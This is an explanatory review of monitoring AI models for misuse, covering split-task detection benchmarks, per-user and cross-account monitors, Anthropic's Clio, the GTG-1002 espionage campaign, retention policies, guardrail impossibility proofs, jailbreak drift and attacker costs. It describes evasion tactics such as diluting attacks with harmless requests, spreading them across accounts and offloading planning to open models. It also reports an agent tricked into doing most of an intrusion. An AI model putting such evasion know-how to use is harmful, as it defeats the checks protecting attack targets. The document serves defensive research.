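A monitor may recognise a task split over several requests too late to prevent harm, or so early that it interrupts harmless work. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measure both errors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents at work, including 582 harmful tasks split into three to thirteen requests and 583 harmless counterparts. For each harmful task, they mark a "harm window" from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal.

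They tested language models as monitors, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless records. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the results on split tasks were:

| What the monitor judged | Harmful tasks flagged at any time | First flag within the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
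| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Monitors caught more tasks when they read the whole conversation, but most of the mistimed flags came before the window. Many of these early flags concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. An early flag isn't always a mistake, because the monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's message just before the agent complied. The figures in the second column are also somewhat too high, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Setting thresholds on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

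In another test, the agent refused the request at the point where it would have taken its first harmful action. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these records on most models. An operator might want to know about such users, but blocking them would add little protection. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, so the rates on real traffic could be quite different.

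### A memory for each user

A score that covers only one conversation resets when a new one starts, so some monitors keep a history for each account. Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark compares this approach with judging each prompt separately. The monitor had to distinguish parts of refused questions from parts of similar questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on single prompts, not much better than chance, and 0.76 after training on the same kind of attack.

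The researchers then drew between 10 and 400 prompts from each simulated user's history, kept the 30 that looked most harmful, and used a language model to classify the user from these prompts together. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, so the benefit depends on how well a model can connect the prompts.

Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts in the buffer works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can push out with harmless requests. Diluting an attack with harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate significantly. One likely reason is that heavy use also makes harmless users look more suspicious. If the buffer holds 30 prompts, a harmless user who sends 400 is judged on the most suspicious 7.5%, while one who sends only 30 is judged on all of them.

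Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, records what a user has obtained rather than how suspicious each message looked. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model checks the responses from every session against the list, and the system flags an account once the user has obtained a set fraction of the components for any attack. Repeating a request adds nothing to the record, and unrelated sessions can't remove anything from it.

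| Monitor | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's inventory | 75.0% | About 95% |

The test used 336 scenarios. If half were attacks, these figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 2% with separate sessions to about 4% with the inventory. Magnet recognises only attacks that experts have broken down into components in advance, and its inventory never shrinks. The components are often innocuous, so a programmer could collect several of them over years of ordinary work.

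Giving a model the entire history doesn't solve the problem either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that received every message in order. Both lost about half their detection rate on attacks rewritten so that no single session revealed them. The complete log fitted easily into the model's context window, so missing text can't explain the second monitor's loss. A buffer of 50 selected messages was the only design whose detection rate held up, but the study had only 54 scenarios in each set and used one family of models.

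### Clustering across accounts

When an attacker spreads requests over several accounts, a provider can look for other signs that the accounts are connected. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses, though they didn't test any of these. A provider can also link requests by content.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used simulated traffic to coding agents to build a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the clusters with the most similar embeddings. When the sum of the highest scores in a cluster exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the related requests from different accounts and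 decides whether to refuse the current one. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay, because the system compares each one with cluster averages instead of the full history.

The attacks were difficult security exercises divided among agents that each knew only part of the task. The researchers mixed them with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

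| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Clustering monitor | Ordinary monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% caught, 2.4–3.1% false positives | 75% caught, 2.7% false positives |
| 100, stricter setting | 66% caught, 1.5% false positives | 55% caught, 1.5% false positives |
| 100, looser setting | 85% caught, 4.3% false positives | 85% caught, 9.0% false positives |

The advantage is modest, and detection fell as harmless traffic grew. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, even the 1.5% rate means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Attacks on a live service are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

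The same memory also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of a prompt under different accounts. Each variant that reached the cluster gave the monitor another example to compare with the next one. Qian and colleagues' stream detectors also combine evidence from several prompts, but they do so to detect an unfamiliar attack method rather than a shared goal.

### How Anthropic summarises usage

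Clustering can also help a provider find misuse that nobody thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries. It gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio reconstructed the known topics of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy.

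For research on general usage, Clio discards groups with too few accounts and removes descriptions with private information. Anthropic switches off both protections for safety investigations, so that a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. They found one network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. No single conversation in the network broke the rules. Another group used an identical complex prompt to generate sexual content, and several other accounts were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the evidence before removing accounts, since Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of a Clio group.

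Clio also helps to find errors in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifier flags on each group of conversations with a separate rating of how concerning the group was. They found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons character statistics and requests for help with CVs, and missed many translations of explicit material. But Clio isn't useful for finding rare attacks, however serious, because a single case doesn't form a pattern.

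### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, that had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. According to Azarafrooz's summary, the attackers passed the intrusion off as authorised security testing, and the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Software outside Anthropic's service divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work.

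Brown and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. This is good evidence that stored records can expose an attack split across sessions, but weaker evidence that monitoring can prevent one, because the agent had already done much of the attackers' work by then.

### Records that providers may not keep

A provider can't connect sessions if it keeps nothing from them. Many businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses. Clio's safety investigations leave out trusted organisations with such agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that from June 9, 2026, the company would keep prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero-retention arrangements. Business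 Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the change would be unpopular and could harm its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

Some large customers objected. According to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Palantir pressed for an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention, and Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work. Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

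Deleting text after 30 days also limits how much evidence a monitor can combine. If an attacker spreads fifty requests evenly over 90 days, only about 17 are stored at any one time. With the distance of 0.01 used above, the ceiling falls from 50.1% to 17.1%, unless the provider keeps a score or summary of the deleted text.

OpenAI chose a different compromise. In August 2026, it announced zero data retention for eligible business customers of its frontier models and previewed a new safety system, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*. According to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*, the system, called Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of misuse.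 OpenAI's staff can't read the prompts or responses behind that signal. Customers can investigate using their own records and share them to appeal a decision.

This protects confidential material, but it makes false alarms harder to recognise. An OpenAI reviewer has to decide with little context or rely on the customer, who may be the person misusing the model. Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction, releasing a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November 2026 that aims to detect misuse without retaining customer data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

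### Mistaken links and old suspicion

An account may not correspond to one person. If a reseller passes hundreds of customers' requests through one account, a monitor that accumulates evidence by account will combine evidence about unrelated people. It might flag a harmful combination that no single customer requested, and banning the account would affect every customer. Clustering by content can also combine evidence about unrelated people when several security teams investigate the same software flaw.

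Keeping evidence for longer also accumulates false alarms against harmless users. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and alarms never expire, 63% of harmless users will have at least one after 1,000 conversations. During testing, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous examples could stay in their clusters too long and cause many false positives. They then removed duplicates and showed the final monitor only the most suspicious examples. A provider could also give evidence less weight as it ages, but a patient attacker could then wait until earlier attempts counted for little.

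### Work outside the provider's view

Even a provider that keeps every record sees only the requests sent to its own service. An attacker can send different parts of a task to different companies, and Isak and Dressman expect that choosing the most compliant model for each part would raise success rates.

The attacker can also keep the plan on a private computer. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 experiments, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can run, planned each attack and sent narrow tasks to the more capable GPT-5.2. The open model solved none of the difficult security exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them with GPT-5.2's help. The monitor had access only to GPT-5.2's side of the work.

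## Adaptive attackers and the delay before a monitor catches up

Most published detection rates come from attacks collected before the test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the monitor and keeps whatever version gets through. Detection rates on collected attacks therefore estimate how a monitor performs against people who aren't trying to beat it.

### The order of moves

An operator has to choose and deploy a rule before it can stop anyone. Attackers then face a fixed rule and can decide when to act. When an attempt is blocked, they lose that one attempt and learn that something in it has to change. Because a single success is enough for them, the operator has to stop every attempt, but usually sees a new kind of attack only after somebody has used it.

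This order can change which monitor is better. A benchmark averages the detection rate $T_a$ over kinds of attack, weighted by how common each kind is. An adaptive attacker picks the kind that the monitor catches least often:

$$T_{\text{benchmark}}=\sum_a w_a T_a \qquad\qquad T_{\text{adaptive}}=\min_a T_a$$

In this invented example, 95% of the attacks in the benchmark are of a common kind and 5% are of a rare kind:

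| | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Common attacks caught | 99% | 80% |
| Rare attacks caught | 40% | 75% |
| Benchmark result | 96% | 80% |
| Result against an attacker who picks the better kind | 40% | 75% |

An operator who relied on the benchmark would choose X, and attackers would switch to the rare kind. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average against a detector whose published attack success rate was 0% in some settings. A rebuilt detector limited the best attack to a 7% success rate but required 13 times as much computation.

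### What the impossibility proofs assume

Three theoretical results suggest that better engineering alone can't end this contest, but each depends on conditions that a real service may not meet.

Attackers can fool image classifiers by altering a picture slightly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered pictures is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, though many researchers had hoped it would be easier. A detector is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon/2$. When the detector accepts a picture, the classifier copies its label. When the detector rejects one, the classifier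 searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and copies that label.

The search always finds something because the original picture is within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and the detector accepts it. The label is always right because anything the search finds is within $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

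The search would take far too long in practice, so the theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. It is mainly useful for checking implausible claims. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Researchers, including Tramèr, had already broken many of these detectors completely.

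The proof requires a measure of distance and an attack that stays close to a harmless original. A jailbreak may be completely different from any harmless prompt, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. It is still a reason to doubt claims that a detector solves a problem on which classifiers have made little progress.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters for language models. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A model that runs long enough can open the puzzle and follow the instructions inside, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no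 access to its internals.

The assumption about speed is realistic, because operators want monitors that use much less compute than the model. The assumption about internals doesn't hold for a probe, which reads the activations of the model it protects. The theorem shows only that some models have no efficient prompt filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. They point out that an apparently contrived weakness in Ethereum smart contracts led to the theft of over $60 million in 2016. That case shows that a theoretical weakness can be exploited in practice, but not how often this happens.

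Their result on output filters applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon are much easier to recognise as harmful.

Vassilev (2025) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, and the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the proof, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

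The proof treats guardrails as a program that checks proofs. It considers the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. This is true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer. A program could search all prompts and proofs and output the first $x$ for which the checker verifies the statement. This program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to record $n$, plus a fixed part, so for a large enough $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. Its output would then contradict the verified statement. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement for large $n$, although many of them are true.

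This result only weakly supports the conclusion about jailbreaks. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a monitor can block a prompt without proving anything about it. A monitor that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, so the conclusion can hold for all guardrails only if they must also let harmless requests through.

Vassilev extends the theorem to prompts of limited length, but his search program has to contain the checker. A prompt of a million tokens is about 4 megabytes of text, while a classifier with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A program can output any prompt that long by storing it, which takes far less space than storing the checker, so the contradiction doesn't arise for such a classifier.

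Even where these proofs apply, they show only that an attack exists, not how long it would take to find, what it would cost or what share of attempts would succeed. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding one, and that new rules still make their task harder because old prompts may stop working. He recommends constant testing, continual updates and plans to limit the damage from successful attacks. According to Help Net Security, the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

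### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector's performance changes as new jailbreaks appear. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT exchanges. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites. The other 3,000 simulate how people might have used 76 jailbreaks from a public website where visitors voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten of these at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising totals. The measured changes therefore depend partly on how realistic this simulation is.

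A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. On the invented service, which gets 100 attacks a day, missed attacks would rise from one every five days to five or six a day.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week. In one version, it learned from correct labels for every prompt. In the other, the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct.

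| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Training the detector on its own labels worked because these jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector still recognised most new versions, and each one it recognised became an example that helped with the next. If a detector labels an attack as harmless, though, retraining teaches it to repeat the mistake. When it started with one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed with no retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also gave no improvement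 over the fixed detector.

*JailbreaksOverTime* describes a behaviour-based check for completely new kinds of attack. When a model gives a harmful response, another model separates the harmful question from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak. This check missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, but many of the additional misses were attempts that had failed.

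The researchers also tested two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful responses, the behaviour check caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14%. The detector had previously missed one jailbreak in 500, but it missed most attacks when the method changed abruptly. The behaviour check can help find such attacks, but it starts only after the model has written a harmful response and needs up to ten more responses for each suspect.

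Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to evade it. They also exclude multi-turn attacks. The rise to 5.5% therefore shows how fast a detector can lose accuracy without anyone targeting it. An attacker who did target it wouldn't have to wait nine months for its accuracy to fall, and might also try to corrupt the labels it learns from.

### From first use to fix

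After people start to use a new jailbreak, someone has to notice it and confirm that it works. The operator then has to retrain the monitor and release the new version. If people use the jailbreak $r$ times a day and the current monitor flags a share $T$ of those uses, the number that pass unflagged before the fix is about

$$r(1-T)\,(d_{\text{notice}}+d_{\text{confirm}}+d_{\text{retrain}}+d_{\text{release}})$$

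where each $d$ is a delay in days.

Suppose people use a new jailbreak 20 times a day on the invented service, and the monitor flags 5% of those uses. The jailbreak produces one alert a day, among about 10,000 false ones. If reviewers read every alert on the day it arrives but overlook 30% of rare attacks, they will take 1.4 days on average to notice the jailbreak. The table compares this with two of the understaffed teams from the earlier section on human review, one with a nine-day backlog and one with ten reviewers who open alerts at random. The times for the remaining steps are assumptions.

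| | All alerts read the same day | Nine-day backlog | Ten reviewers opening alerts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1.4 days | 10.4 days | 15 days |
| Confirming | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Retraining and testing | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Release | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 6.4 days | 15.4 days | 20 days |
| Unflagged uses | 122 | 293 | 380 |

Clearing the backlog would prevent 171 unflagged uses, while cutting retraining from three days to one would prevent only 38. Raising the monitor's threshold helps a small team see more known attacks, but it could delay the discovery of new ones, because a new jailbreak's few alerts may score too low to stay in the queue.

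Developers can also learn of a jailbreak from people outside the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If so, some of the delay occurs while the person who found the jailbreak decides whom to tell.

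To confirm a report, the operator has to reproduce the attack and judge whether the answers are dangerous. The operator can then update the defense faster if the monitor is separate from the model. Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training in deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive, whereas an operator can update a small classifier much more often. The operator also needs to test the new version on harmless traffic before releasing it. A quick fix can still be imprecise. For example, the classifier that Anthropic released 19 days after the June 2026 export controls flags more harmless coding requests.

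### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a monitor can learn from very few examples of a new attack. They used six attack strategies against three models, each protected by a classifier that reads the prompt. From one successful example of each strategy, a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations that asked for other harmful things. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the imitations and harmless prompts.

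The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants of the strategies that the classifier hadn't seen. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. They adjusted the threshold to keep refusals at their original level, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly in the tests.

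A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the original strategies. It did much worse on the variants, because the patterns describe an attack's wording, which is easy to change.

These results cover only the retraining step. The experiment gave the operator confirmed examples of successful attacks, so it left out the time needed to notice and confirm them. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, so none were designed to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system learns may be able to exploit it. They add that rapid response suits threats where each failure does little damage. If a single answer can cause serious harm, retraining after the attack is too late to prevent it.

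### Bounties and severity ratings

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which can help the operator notice them sooner. In summer 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, where researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

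A bounty helps if a friendly researcher finds a jailbreak before an attacker does. If ten friendly researchers and one attacker search equally hard in the same way, one of the researchers will find a given jailbreak first ten times out of eleven. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring works best when most of the people who find jailbreaks are benevolent and use methods similar to those of attackers. A bounty gives much less protection against an attacker who searches where nobody else does.

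More reports also mean more work for reviewers, who have to decide which to handle first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft rating for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
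|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

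Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July. Its draft gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw, but its capability gain is zero now that every scanner detects Log4Shell. Reviewers can raise a rating above the calculated level, for example when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

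Such a rating shortens the delay for the most serious reports and may lengthen it for the rest. It also depends on an accurate first assessment, and ease of discovery can jump from 0 to 3 as soon as someone posts the jailbreak online.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders argue that a monitor doesn't have to stop every attack if it makes attacks expensive enough. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks costly to produce. A monitor can make a jailbreak harder to find, put the attacker's account at risk and help the operator to end the jailbreak's useful life sooner. These effects combine in the average cost of one successful answer:

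$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{F}{m}+\frac{c+bA}{p}$$

Here $F$ is the cost of finding the jailbreak and $m$ is the number of times it succeeds before the fix. Each attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and leads to a ban with probability $b$, and a new account costs $A$. In this invented example, an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time:

| | Cost to find | Successes before the fix | Cost per success |
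|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1.20 |
| Jailbreak harder to find | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.20 |
| Faster fix | $1,000 | 20 | $50.20 |
| Both | $10,000 | 20 | $500.20 |
| Both, and one attempt in ten loses a $50 account | $10,000 | 20 | $510.20 |

Making the jailbreak harder to find and fixing it faster multiply each other's effect. Bans add only $10 to this attacker's costs, but they matter more to someone who copies a public jailbreak for free, whose cost rises from 20 cents to $10.20. Bans work less well if attackers can replace accounts cheaply and the provider can't link the new accounts to the old ones. Disguising requests to evade a monitor may also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker.

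Measurements by outside testers support the claim that safeguards have made jailbreaks harder to find. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours (UKTN, 2025), but every system tested was still vulnerable.

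Protection also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed improvements to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. This is consistent with how trained classifiers work, since they protect only the subjects that someone has chosen to cover.

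The AI Security Institute's most recent published figure is from May 2026, when its team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February, the institute had reported that an automated attack could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's own tests suggest greater resistance, with one serious vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of paid work, but the two figures aren't comparable because the testers, targets and definitions of success differed.

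Six hours is long compared with ten minutes but short compared with the time a fix can take. Suppose an attacker needs $S$ days to find a jailbreak, the operator needs $D$ days to fix it, and the attacker then starts again from nothing. The attacker will have a working jailbreak for a share $D/(D+S)$ of the time:

| | Fix takes 6.4 days | Fix takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Search takes 6 hours | 96% | 80% |
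| Search takes 10 days | 39% | 9% |

The ten-day search is 40 times as long as the six-hour one, the same ratio that the institute measured between its two models. If a search takes six hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak most of the time, even when each fix takes only a day. This calculation understates the attacker's advantage because an attacker can look for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. But it also ignores bans and assumes that each new search is no harder than the last, which overstates the advantage.

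Whether such costs deter attackers depends on what they want. At an assumed $150 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $900. That could make a small fraud unprofitable, but it is trivial for a government or for a criminal group that can use the result hundreds of times. An attacker who needs only one answer isn't affected by how soon the operator fixes the jailbreak afterwards.

Attackers can also move to a service with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates that the most resistant models tested would have cost at least 240 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5. That higher cost protects the public only from attackers who need something Grok 4.5 can't do.
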